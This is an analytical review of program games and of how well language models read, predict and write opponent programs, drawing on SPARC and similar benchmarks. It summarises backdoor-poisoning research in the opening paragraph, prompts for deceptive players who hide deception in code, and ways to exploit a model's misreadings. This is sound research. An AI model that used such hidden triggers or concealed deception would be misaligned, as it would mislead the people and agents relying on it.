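An opponent might also want to mislead its reader. A poisoned language model hides behaviour behind a trigger, much as a program might defect only against certain opponents. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million parameters to write gibberish after a trigger word. Reading the weights without code, Astra told the poisoned model from a clean one in all 10 runs if the poison was present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 if it came at the end, but it never found the trigger. Decoys also misled Astra when Sharifi-Zarchi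 and Bahmani asked it to merge pairs of classifiers. They trained idle units in some of the classifiers to look active, and as this training grew stronger, Astra's successes fell from 10 out of 10 to 2.

Reading weights could make CliqueBot less brittle. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had Astra either prove that two networks give the same output for every input in a given range or find a counterexample. Astra was right in all 15 cases. A version of CliqueBot with this ability could recognize a copy of itself whose hidden units were in a different order.

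None of these researchers had a model play a match based on what it had read. The closest case is Crayton's writing task, where the model chose a strategy for a given set of opponents but received their strategies in English.

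## Whether language models can predict an opponent's program

Source code should be easier for a language model to read than a list of weights, since models train on large amounts of code. Before Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play against each other, they tested how well models understand game strategies written as code. Their benchmark, SPARC, measures whether a model can tell from a strategy's code that it will cooperate.

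### The SPARC benchmark

SPARC consists of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma from the Axelrod Python library, an open collection that researchers use to run tournaments. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 make random choices. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner labeled a strategy cooperative only if it cooperated in every round of a ten-round game against a program that always cooperates. The model sees the code and must answer yes or no to whether an opponent running it will cooperate in every round if the model does.

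A model could answer many of these questions from names and comments alone, so the benchmark has three versions. The original keeps the names. The masked version removes comments and replaces class names with uninformative ones. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings. A simplified tit-for-tat looks like this in plain form:

```python
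class TitForTat:
    def strategy(self, opponent_moves):
        if not opponent_moves:
            return "C"
        return opponent_moves[-1]
```

And with all names scrambled:

```python
class Qz81:
    def vkT(self, m0xR):
        if not m0xR:
            return "C"
        return m0xR[-1]
```

The two programs behave identically. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

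| Model | How it answered | Original | Masked | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | Reasoning model | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Reasoning model | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **GPT-4.1** | Step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **GPT-4.1** | Directly | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| **Mistral Small** | Step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Mistral Small** | Directly | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

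Reasoning step by step helped all ten models tested with and without it, and it nearly doubled Mistral Small's score on the original code. Even with this reasoning, all ten did worse on scrambled code than on the original, and their average error rate rose from 17.5% to 23.7%. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of scrambling as minor, which seems a little generous. Still, the models kept most of their accuracy without the names. Some of that accuracy may come from memory, though, because the library is public and a model could recognize a familiar strategy by its structure.

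### Comparison with a constant answer

A model that always gives the more common answer has an accuracy equal to the share of strategies with that answer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report this share, but their weakest result gives a rough lower limit for it.

Suppose a model says "yes" to a fraction t of the cooperative strategies and "no" to a fraction s of the others. If its answers are unrelated to the labels, t + s = 1, and if they are at all informative, t + s is higher. The model's accuracy is an average of t and s, weighted by the shares of the two labels. It is therefore at least m(t + s), where m is the share of the rarer label, and so at least m. Mistral Small scored 40.2%, which means that the rarer label covers at most about 40% of the strategies and the commoner one at least about 60%. (Chance could shift this by a few points, and the argument fails if the model's answers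 were systematically backwards or often invalid.)

Always giving the more common answer would therefore have matched or beaten four of the ten models when they answered directly. o4-mini's 88% accuracy is better than a constant answer if the more common label covers less than 88% of the strategies. How much better depends on the exact share, which is missing. If the share is 60%, o4-mini avoids 70% of the errors that a constant answer would make, but if it is 80%, o4-mini avoids only 40%.

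Models were significantly less accurate on strategies that make random choices, and some of those errors may be unavoidable. A strategy that defects with 5% probability each round has about a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. If its label comes from a single match, even a reader that understands the code perfectly will be wrong about 40% of the time.

### Conditional and unconditional cooperators

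CooperateBot and tit-for-tat have the same SPARC label because both always cooperate with a cooperator, but a player needs to treat them differently. Over ten rounds, always defecting earns 50 against CooperateBot and 14 against tit-for-tat, while always cooperating earns 30 against either. A model could therefore get a perfect SPARC score without being able to tell them apart. The other label covers both DefectBot and a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round and reciprocates after that.

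A second question, whether the strategy keeps cooperating with an opponent that always defects, would separate the two cooperators. PrudentBot's two tests work in much the same way.

SPARC also probably leaves out programs that read their opponents and includes only strategies that respond to moves. Its 239 strategies are close in number to the 243 in the Axelrod Python library's main list, which, according to the library's page *Access collections of strategies*, holds strategies that obey the rules of Robert Axelrod's original tournament. The library's *Classification of strategies* treats inspecting source code as breaking those rules. If so, SPARC does not test whether a language model can predict a program whose behaviour may depend on the model's own prediction, which the model would have to do in a program game if a player's program asked it what the opponent will do.

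A player facing one of SPARC's strategies has little need to predict what it will do, because the player can run the code for ten rounds, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did to get the labels. Prediction becomes useful when running the opponent's program is too slow or would never end, for example because that program would run the player's program in turn.

Language models can also help with prediction by writing code for a computer to run. In *Modeling others' minds as code* (2025), Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do this for agents whose programs are hidden. A language model proposes short programs that could explain an agent's observed actions, and the method weighs them using probabilistic inference. A player can use these programs in place of its opponent's actual program, but only in situations similar to those it has observed.

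### Longer programs and newer models

SPARC's models date from 2024 and 2025. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests more recent ones on a harder task. The models receive a Python or C++ program and its input, and must state the exact output without running anything. The benchmark has 400 cases, each with a short and a long run of the same program. In one case, the short run goes through a loop five times and the long run 1,002 times. Two further questions ask for the values of some variables partway through the long run's loop and just after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among completed replies:

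| Model | Short run | Long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning** | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning** | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning** | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| **Qwen 3.8 27B, high reasoning** | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

These scores are not comparable with SPARC's, because a model can rarely guess an exact output by luck. But they suggest that the best recent models can follow a typical ten-round strategy if they reason first. A program that runs a long chain of simulations or searches through many proofs is more like the long runs. Length is probably not the only reason those runs were harder, because the longer inputs also changed the numbers involved and the paths taken through the code. The hardest cases all used one routine from a graph library,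 and GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered only 6 of 120 questions about it correctly.

A model that writes software well may not be able to predict what a program will do. The same benchmark paper cites an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version of Code World Model, which Meta trained on records of programs running step by step. Adding these records to the training data raised the model's accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but hardly changed its score at fixing real software problems, which went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

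### A FairBot that makes reading errors

Consider a version of FairBot that asks a language model whether the opponent will cooperate, then cooperates if the answer is yes. Let α be the probability that the model mistakes a defector for a cooperator, and β the probability that it mistakes a cooperator for a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in a single round, the opponent earns

3(1 − β) by cooperating, and
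5α + (1 − α) = 1 + 4α by defecting.

The opponent gets more by cooperating than by defecting if 4α + 3β is less than 2. If the two error rates are equal, this requires accuracy above 5/7, the same threshold as in the previous section's example of reading weights. If both rates are 12%, which is o4-mini's overall error rate on masked code, the opponent gets 2.64 by cooperating and 1.48 by defecting.

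But a reader with a 12% overall error rate can have a much higher α. Suppose 80% of the strategies in a test are cooperative and the reader misjudges only the rest. It then approves 60% of the defectors. Against a FairBot that relies on this reader, defecting earns 3.4 and cooperating earns 3. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reader's safety unless it is reported with the two error rates.

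When two of these programs meet, the outcome depends heavily on how they read each other. If each model classifies the other program as a whole and correctly identifies it as a conditional cooperator 88% of the time, both players cooperate in 77% of games. Each player's average payoff is then about 2.87, close to the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation.

Errors do more damage if they build up along a chain of simulations. Take two grounded FairBots that cooperate blindly with probability ε, and suppose that they misread each simulated action with probability e. Their probability of cooperating, c, then satisfies

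c = ε + (1 − ε)[(1 − e)c + e(1 − c)].

With ε = 0.05 and e = 0.12, c is only 0.59, and each player earns about 2.42. Without reading errors, both would always cooperate. The chain is about 20 steps long on average, so the "cooperate" at its end often changes to "defect" and back before it reaches the top.

A larger ε shortens the chain, but it also makes defection more profitable. With an error rate of e = 0.12, full cooperation is a best response to such a program only if ε is at most 1/6. This is half the limit for a reader that makes no errors. At ε = 1/6, two of these programs cooperate 73% of the time.

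These calculations assume that errors are random and independent. A real model may misread the same program in the same way every time, which an opponent could exploit by testing defecting programs on a copy of the model until it misclassifies one as cooperative, then submitting that program to earn 5. SPARC does not measure this risk, because its strategies come from a library built for tournaments, not from players trying to mislead a language model. The original FairBot avoids the problem by cooperating only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

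### Termination and proof

Another way to reduce errors is to ask the model several times. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tried this on whether a program ever stops, a question that also comes up in program games. Nobody can observe that a program runs forever by running it for a finite time, as *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on Code World Model, notes.

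Sultan and colleagues used 2,328 C programs from a competition for software verification tools, 65.6% of which terminate on every input. Under the competition's scoring, a correct "terminates" earns 2 points, but giving that answer for a program that can run forever loses 32. Wrongly answering that a program can run forever loses 16, and "unknown" scores 0. Always answering "terminates" would therefore average about −9.7 points per program, even though it would be right about two-thirds of the time.

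The models answered each question 20 times. Sultan and colleagues then drew ten of those answers at random and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers among the ten agreed. Scored this way, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third in the 2025 competition, behind the specialized tool PROTON. The voting rule helped weaker models most, raising Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895.

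A FairBot could likewise be designed to cooperate only if all ten readings of its opponent's program predict cooperation. If each reading had an independent 12% chance of error, this rule would catch practically every defector but also reject 72% of cooperators. GPT-5's errors, however, were far from independent. If each of its answers had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, ten answers would disagree on about 18% of programs, whereas they disagreed on 3%. Repeated readings by one model would therefore make a FairBot reject few additional cooperators, but would give it little protection against a program that the model consistently misreads.

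A checked proof offers better protection than a model's answer alone. When a model answered that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an endless path through the program, which an automatic checker then tested. GPT-5 gave a valid path for only 41.4% of its correct "runs forever" answers, and Claude for 40.7%. Most of the rejected paths had the right format but did not describe a possible infinite run.

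A FairBot can give its opponent a reason to cooperate even if it often fails to find proofs. If it cooperates only when a checker accepts a proof that the opponent cooperates, α is zero, and the opponent does better by cooperating as long as β is below 2/3, which means the model must prove more than a third of the true cases. At a success rate of 41.4%, the opponent would get 1.24 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. This is only an illustration, because proving that a program cooperates may be easier or harder than proving that it runs forever.

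### The program inequivalence game

Language models can also practise reading programs that another model has designed to fool them. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, set up a game between a generator and an evaluator:

1. The generator receives a program P and writes a variant Q, along with an input on which the two give different results.
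2. A computer runs both programs on that input. If the results are the same, the generator loses.
3. The evaluator sees P and Q but not the input. It wins if it finds any input on which the programs differ, and otherwise the generator wins.

The generator therefore tries to make the difference hard to notice. The referee only has to run the programs, so the game needs no formal proofs. Each run has a randomized time limit. If the limit were fixed, the generator could write a variant that waits until just after the limit and then gives the same output as P.

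Miceli Barone and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as both the generator and the evaluator. They trained the generator for seven rounds, favouring variants that the evaluator missed at least half the time, and then trained the evaluator once. The evaluator's success rate rose from 75.99% to 86.98% on variants of the programs used in training, and from 88.37% to 91.67% on variants of programs that neither player had seen.

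The skill did not transfer reliably to other tasks. In one test, the model must choose which of two snippets is correct after the names of two built-in Python functions are swapped. When answering directly, GPT-4o mini improved from 1.65% to 5.35% after training, while GPT-4.1 nano fell from 2.80% to 2.50% after similar training. Gains at detecting security flaws were mostly below one percentage point.

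A deceptive player in a program game has a task much like the generator's. The player wants a program that looks like a conditional cooperator but defects against a particular opponent. A version of CliqueBot that cooperates with any program that behaves like itself would need to detect such differences in behavior, and an evaluator's failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If programs can run without a time limit, no algorithm can always decide whether two of them are equivalent. The generator could also hide the difference behind a cryptographic puzzle, a tactic that Miceli Barone and colleagues tried to discourage.

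FairBot's reader has an easier task in one respect, because it only has to predict how the opponent responds to FairBot's own program and doesn't have to search for an input that makes the opponent defect. Suppose an opponent defects only when a cryptographic hash of the other player's code equals a certain value. An evaluator has almost no chance of finding a program with that hash, but FairBot can hash its own code and check whether the result matches.

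## Language models rewriting programs against each other

A model that can predict what a program will do may still be unable to write a good reply to it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this by having copies of Kimi-K2, an open language model from Moonshot AI, submit programs to play against each other, see the results and submit new ones. Only o4-mini scored higher than Kimi-K2's 86.7% on the original code in their SPARC benchmark.

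### How a match works

Each run lasts ten meta-rounds, and each meta-round has four steps:

1. Each player's model receives the rules, its aim, the history of earlier meta-rounds and the program its opponent submitted last time.
2. It analyses that program and describes a strategy in English, which the opponent never sees.
3. A second prompt has it turn the description into a Python function.
4. The two functions play ten rounds of the base game. Each function receives both players' past moves, its own source code and the opponent's current source code.

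Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each experiment ten times, with two base games. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### The Coin Game

The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move on a small grid whose edges wrap around. The grid always holds one red and one blue coin, and when a player collects one, another of the same colour appears at a random position. A player gets 1 point for any coin it collects and loses 2 points whenever the opponent collects a coin of the player's colour.

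A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin belongs to the opponent, the opponent loses 2 points. A coin therefore adds 1 to the joint score when its owner takes it and subtracts 1 when the other player does. If both players ignore colour, about half the coins they take belong to the other player, so their joint score averages zero.

Tit-for-tat is harder to write for the Coin Game than for the prisoner's dilemma, because no single move means "cooperate". A program has to work out from its opponent's path which coins the opponent is after. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also chose the game because it requires models to devise their own strategy, whereas models have seen many descriptions of tit-for-tat in training.

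### Three aims

The players were all copies of the same model, but they had different instructions:

- **Payoff maximisers** should get the highest final score they can and defend it.
- **Cooperative players** should also maximise their score, but as cooperatively as possible and without deceiving or harming the opponent. They may defend themselves against exploitation.
- **Deceptive players** should maximise their score and may mislead the opponent where this helps. Their prompt reminds them that the opponent will see their code, and tells them to have any deception built in without revealing it there.

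Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner paired the three types in all six possible ways. In general, every type earned the most against cooperative players. Payoff maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing. Cooperative players earned less against the other two types than against each other, which suggests moderate exploitation. Deceptive players did not substantially outscore their opponents.

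The cooperative players' results do not show how a purely generous program would fare, because their instructions allowed them to retaliate.

### How the programs responded to each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another model, GPT-4o, judge every program from the second meta-round on. The judge saw the player's description and code, along with the opponent's description and code from the previous meta-round. It looked for five features:

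| Feature | What the program does | Where the judge found it |
|---|---|---|
| **Counter-measure** | Defends against the opponent's last program | Mostly cooperative players; also payoff maximisers |
| **Exploitation attempt** | Uses a weakness in the opponent's last program | Most often deceptive players; also payoff maximisers |
| **Direct imitation** | Copies the opponent's core logic | Mainly cooperative players, occasionally |
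| **Feint** | Is designed mainly to mislead | Almost only deceptive players |
| **Independent development** | Shows no reaction to the opponent's last program | 9.9% of cases across all players |

The 9.9% figure is limited evidence that the model nearly always took its opponent's last program into account, because the strategy prompt told it to begin by analysing that program, so nearly every description would have mentioned it. The judge also read these descriptions, which state what the player intended, so its labels are better evidence of what the model was trying to do than of what its programs did.

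### Tracing whether a program reads its opponent

To find out whether the functions themselves used the opponent's code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner borrowed a technique from software security called taint analysis. It marks the input that contains the opponent's code, then marks every variable, function call and condition that depends on it. Here is a made-up program to illustrate this:

```python
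def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    hits = opponent_program_code.count('return "D"')
    if hits > 1:
        return "D"
    if not opp_history:
        return "C"
    return opp_history[-1]
```

The analysis marks `opponent_program_code`, then `hits`, then the condition `hits > 1`, so this program counts as one that reads its opponent, although it reads poorly. Its own text contains `return "D"` twice, once in the search and once as an instruction, so two copies of it defect against each other in every round. It starts by cooperating with a program that consists of a single `return "D"`.

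In both games, use of the opponent's code was highest in the first meta-round and then dropped sharply. This makes sense because in the first meta-round the model has no earlier program to study. To respond to the opponent's strategy before seeing any moves, it has to write a function that reads the opponent's code. In later meta-rounds, the model can read the opponent's last program itself and write a function that responds to it.

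In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler with each meta-round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner explain that the model soon found variants of tit-for-tat, which do nearly as well as possible and are hard to exploit, and stopped writing code to analyse the opponent. In the Coin Game, the programs became more complex until the last meta-round, when they became slightly simpler, but they too used the opponent's code less after the start.

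Thus the model that wrote the programs, rather than the programs themselves, did most of the reading. The model's reading cannot protect a cooperator during the current match, so protection has to come from reacting to the opponent's moves or from the prospect of retaliation in the next meta-round.

### A deceptive program

The appendix prints in full one program that a deceptive player wrote in the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game run against a payoff maximiser. In its description, the model wrote that the opponent's last program was greedy and predictable and didn't react to the code it received. The new program is meant to try each possible move, simulate the opponent's greedy reply and choose the move with the best result.

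The description also explains how to hide this. The program should reuse some of the opponent's functions to look "harmless and familiar". It should contain a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move`, and its comments should present it as a slightly improved greedy rule.

Little of this deception survived in the finished program. It has no decoy and no comments (the coding prompt forbids comments), and it does not hide the loop that simulates the opponent's reply. It does reuse the opponent's functions and give its scoring function a bland name. It never uses the opponent's current code, so its information about the opponent comes entirely from the previous meta-round.

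Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the program as a one-step minimax search, but its look-ahead has no effect. It predicts the opponent's move from the opponent's position and the coins, so the prediction is the same whichever move it is considering. It then subtracts the opponent's predicted gain from its own, which lowers every option's score by the same amount. The program therefore behaves as if it followed a much simpler rule:

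1. If the opponent's coin is one step away, take it.
2. Otherwise, if its own coin is one step away, take that.
3. Otherwise, make the first move on the list.

The program prefers the opponent's coin because it tries to maximise its lead, although its instructions were to maximise its own score and both coins are worth 1 point to it. A judge that had read the description could easily have labelled this program a feint and an exploitation attempt. This one example shows how far a program can fall short of its description, but not how common such errors were.

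### Programs that look for similarity

Each function also receives its own source code, so a model could write CliqueBot in one line. Rewriting could also get around CliqueBot's sensitivity to small differences in the text, since a player can copy the opponent's program exactly so that the two match in the next meta-round. But if both players copy at the same time, they swap programs and still defect.

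In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. The programs were to search the opponent's code for keywords and patterns, such as signs that it compares itself with its opponent. The model wrote two programs independently for each of ten runs, and each pair played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After both had cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

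These totals are consistent with, for example, eight pairs that cooperated throughout and two that mostly defected. The programs did much better than CliqueBot would with independently written programs, but this doesn't show that they recognised similarity. Tit-for-tat also keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, and the prompt recommended starting with cooperation and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback. Separating these explanations would require running the programs against dissimilar opponents that make the same moves.

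### What language models do without code

The main experiment has the same problem, because cooperation could come from the ten repeated rounds rather than the visible code. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models cooperate in several arrangements that do not involve reading code. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The models chose their own moves instead of writing programs.

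In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. This means that the average payoff is always 1 plus the share of cooperative moves, so the cooperation rate follows directly from the payoffs:

| Arrangement | Average payoff | Cooperation rate |
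|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 1.10 | 10% |
| **New partner each round, with a record of past play** | 1.36 to 1.41 | 36% to 41% |
| **Repeated rounds with the same partner** | 1.77 | 77% |
| **Single round with a mediator** | 1.83 | 83% |
| **Single round with a payment contract** | 1.84 | 84% |

Most of the cooperation in the plain single-round game came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time. The newer models almost always defected. Repetition alone raised cooperation to 77%, even though the models saw only the last three rounds.

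The mediator is the arrangement most like a program game. It is a third party that moves for players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can see. For instance, it can cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. The models proposed the plans and voted on which to use. Their 83% cooperation rate suggests that they can use a conditional commitment well in a single round. However, they did not have to analyse another player's program, because the mediator only checks who has delegated.

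### What caused the cooperation

In every run that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe, the models could see their opponent's code, so the results don't isolate the effect of transparency. Tewolde and colleagues' repeated game is a useful baseline but not a matched control, because it used different models, which did not know which round would be the last. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's runs, Kimi-K2 knew that each prisoner's dilemma match had ten rounds, which ought to make cooperation harder, but it could rewrite its program and meet the same opponent again.

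The drop in code use suggests that repetition accounts for much of the cooperation in the later meta-rounds, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. As the programs relied more on past moves, they used the code they received less. But this doesn't rule out an effect of transparency. A player might avoid submitting an exploitative program because the opponent's model will see it in the next meta-round, and this would not show up as code use in either program.

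Three changes to the experiment would separate these effects:

- **Hide the current code from the functions.** If cooperation stays the same, reading during play was not needed.
- **Hide the previous program from the models.** They could still learn from past moves and payoffs, so any difference would show what reading between meta-rounds adds.
- **Play one round per match.** The functions would have no past moves to react to, and a model that wanted to make its cooperation conditional within the match would have to use the opponent's code.

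The tenth round of the existing matches would also be informative because it is the last. A program gains by defecting in that round against ordinary tit-for-tat, but an opponent that reads its code could detect the planned defection and respond in advance. High cooperation in the tenth round would therefore be better evidence of code reading than a high average over the whole match, though a model might also cooperate there for the sake of the next meta-round.

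Other researchers have already built much of the version without code reading. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models also describe a strategy in words, which is then turned into Python, but the programs play an ordinary iterated prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 rounds per match. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same two steps to produce 9,216 programs that choose their moves based on the history of the game. A proper control would use this design with the same model, aims and match length as the version with visible code.

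Duclaux and colleagues isolated the effect of transparency and found that it increases cooperation, but they used a fixed library of proof-based programs and no language models. In their single-round prisoner's dilemma, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. With full transparency, all of the probability is on the actual program. With no transparency, the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, so the players are effectively in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. No one has tested whether transparency has the same effect on programs that language models write.

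### Matches with visible and hidden code

The most direct comparison of visible and hidden code comes from a purely competitive setting. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, had language models write programs for games such as poker and simulated tank combat. The models could revise their code between rounds, normally without seeing the opponent's. In one experiment, they received a copy of the opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each pairing:

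| Model | Rounds won with visible code | Change from hidden code | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

The ranking stayed the same, and the model that looked least often gained the most. Each model played only 300 rounds, and rounds within a tournament are not independent, so the changes in win rate could partly be due to chance. (The main text says the game was Core War, while an appendix says Halite. The ranking fits Halite better, since Claude was well ahead of GPT-5 in Core War in the main results.)

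This suggests that access to an opponent's code does not automatically help a model write a better reply. But we can learn little from it about cooperation, because one player's win was the other's loss. The programs also could not read each other during play, so the experiment tested only the models' reading between rounds.

### Single-round games with newer models

Kimi-K2 is now well behind the best models, and a newer model might write programs that read their opponents more reliably. No published study appears to have had 2026 models write programs against each other in a single-round program game. (*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) does use visible strategies, but players write them in prose and a language model interprets them.)

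The closest evidence comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which tested nine models, most of them from 2026, in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Without any information about how similar they were to their opponent, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave the models a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten trials, but never at 100%.

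Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. If they also assumed that an opponent who didn't match them would defect, then with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a similarity of s, cooperating would earn 3s on average and defecting would earn 1, so cooperating would earn more when s exceeds one third. This reasoning is controversial because a player's choice doesn't cause its opponent to choose the same way. A conditional cooperator in a program game doesn't need this reasoning, because its action depends on the opponent's program.

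The models also overestimated how similar other models were to them. When they judged similarity from another model's answers and explanations, they consistently rated that model as very similar to themselves, and they cooperated more reliably than when they received a calculated score. Some cooperated even when the score was random noise. An opponent could exploit this by giving similar answers beforehand and then defecting, because the game doesn't tie its choice to those answers.

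## Language models as best-response programmers

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's matches, Kimi-K2 had one attempt per meta-round to answer its opponent's last program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* gives a model several attempts and tests each one before the opponent moves again. Its algorithm, Programmatic Iterated Best Response (PIBR), works as follows for two players:

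1. Each player starts with an initial program.
2. Player 2's program stays fixed. A language model reads its source code and writes a program for Player 1 in reply.
3. The new program runs in an isolated environment. If it crashes or fails a test, the model receives the error message.
4. The new program plays several games against Player 2's program, and the model receives a record of every state, move and reward.
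5. The model tries again with this feedback, for a set number of attempts.
6. The algorithm records the resulting pair of programs and their joint payoff. The players then swap roles, so that Player 2 replies to Player 1.
7. After a set number of swaps, the algorithm returns the recorded pair with the highest joint payoff.

A tool called TextGrad turns the errors and payoffs into written feedback and uses it to revise the prompt for the next attempt, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

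### Tests with shared payoffs

The experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini. Three of them were single-round games with three actions per player, in which both players always receive the same payoff. One was the Climbing Game:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

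PIBR immediately reached the best joint payoff in this game (22) and in a simpler one (6). In the third game, which penalizes some matching choices, it reached the best outcome after one update.

Strict best responses would not always reach the joint payoff of 22. Against an opponent that picks at random, A averages about −6.3, B about −7.7 and C about 3.7, so Player 1 replies with C. Player 2's best reply to C is B, which pays 6, and Player 1's best reply to B is also B, which pays 7. Neither player can then gain by changing alone, so the joint payoff stays at 14. Either PIBR's initial programs already favoured A, or the model identified the cell with the highest joint payoff and wrote programs to reach it.

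A comment in Player 2's final program gives some support to the second explanation: "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." Comments don't affect how a program plays, but the model that writes the reply can read them. Neither player could gain by lying in this game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same comment would be little evidence of cooperation unless the code also committed to it.

The fourth task was harder. Two players collected food on a five-by-five grid, and both had to load each item at the same moment. Some games came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average fluctuated widely and fell in the later steps. PIBR returned the programs from the sixteenth step because they had the highest average, though with averages this noisy, that was probably partly due to luck.

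The foraging programs printed in the study suggest one cause of the instability. Player 2's program chooses a food item, scores the squares next to it and looks for a move that lands on one of them. If the food is more than two steps away, no such move exists, and the program moves at random. Feedback from whole games showed that the players did badly, but it evidently did not help the model find this mistake.

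### Whether PIBR finds program equilibria

According to the study, PIBR "seeks program equilibria rather than black-box Nash equilibria". The experiments support this only in a trivial sense.

According to the study, the finished programs receive only the history of the game, not the opponent's code. Both final programs for the Climbing Game play A every time.

Because the players share payoffs, they also don't need conditional programs to enforce the best outcome. The best cell is always an ordinary Nash equilibrium, since no other cell gives either player a higher payoff. Duclaux and colleagues' result for programs with fixed actions therefore implies that two programs that always play A are also in program equilibrium. They would be just as stable if neither player could read the other's code.

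Finally, PIBR chooses its result by joint payoff and does not check whether either player could do better by changing its program. This is harmless when both players want the same thing, but not when their interests conflict. The study justifies exchanging code openly for fully cooperative tasks, and for zero-sum games when the aim is to compute an equilibrium, but the prisoner's dilemma is neither kind of game. An appendix proves that two FairBots are in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but the experiments include neither FairBot nor that game.

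### PIBR on the prisoner's dilemma

We can work out what PIBR would do in a single-round prisoner's dilemma if the model always found a best response. Suppose first that programs can only play fixed actions and that both players start by cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Step | Who rewrites | Player 1 | Player 2 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Nobody | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6 |
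| **1** | Player 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 |
| **2** | Player 2 | Defects | Defects | 2 |
| **3** | Player 1 | Defects | Defects | 2 |

The players end up in mutual defection and stay there. But PIBR's last step returns the recorded pair of programs with the highest joint payoff. The algorithm does not record the starting pair, so it returns the pair from step 1, where Player 2 cooperates and gets 0. That pair is not an equilibrium, since Player 2 would gain by defecting.

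Now suppose that each program receives the opponent's code when it runs, so that the test games in step 4 show how the opponent's program reacts to each candidate. The best replies to four familiar programs are then:

| Opponent's program | Best payoff | Programs that earn it |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 5 | DefectBot, PrudentBot |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot |
| **FairBot** | 3 | CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot |
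| **PrudentBot** | 3 | FairBot, PrudentBot |

Suppose that both players start with CooperateBot and Player 1 switches to DefectBot. Player 2 can reply with DefectBot or FairBot and gets 1 either way. If the model writes DefectBot, which is much simpler, the players are stuck in mutual defection again. If it writes FairBot, Player 1's best reply is to cooperate. If Player 1 does so with another FairBot, both get 3 and neither can gain by changing. But CooperateBot is an equally good reply, and if Player 1 chooses it, Player 2 can gain by switching to DefectBot. This is the same tie that lets populations drift.

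Run-time access to the opponent's code is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the model to write a conditional cooperator. For each of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, some program with a fixed action does as well as any program that reads the opponent's code, so a model that sees only its payoff against one of them has no reason to write a conditional cooperator.

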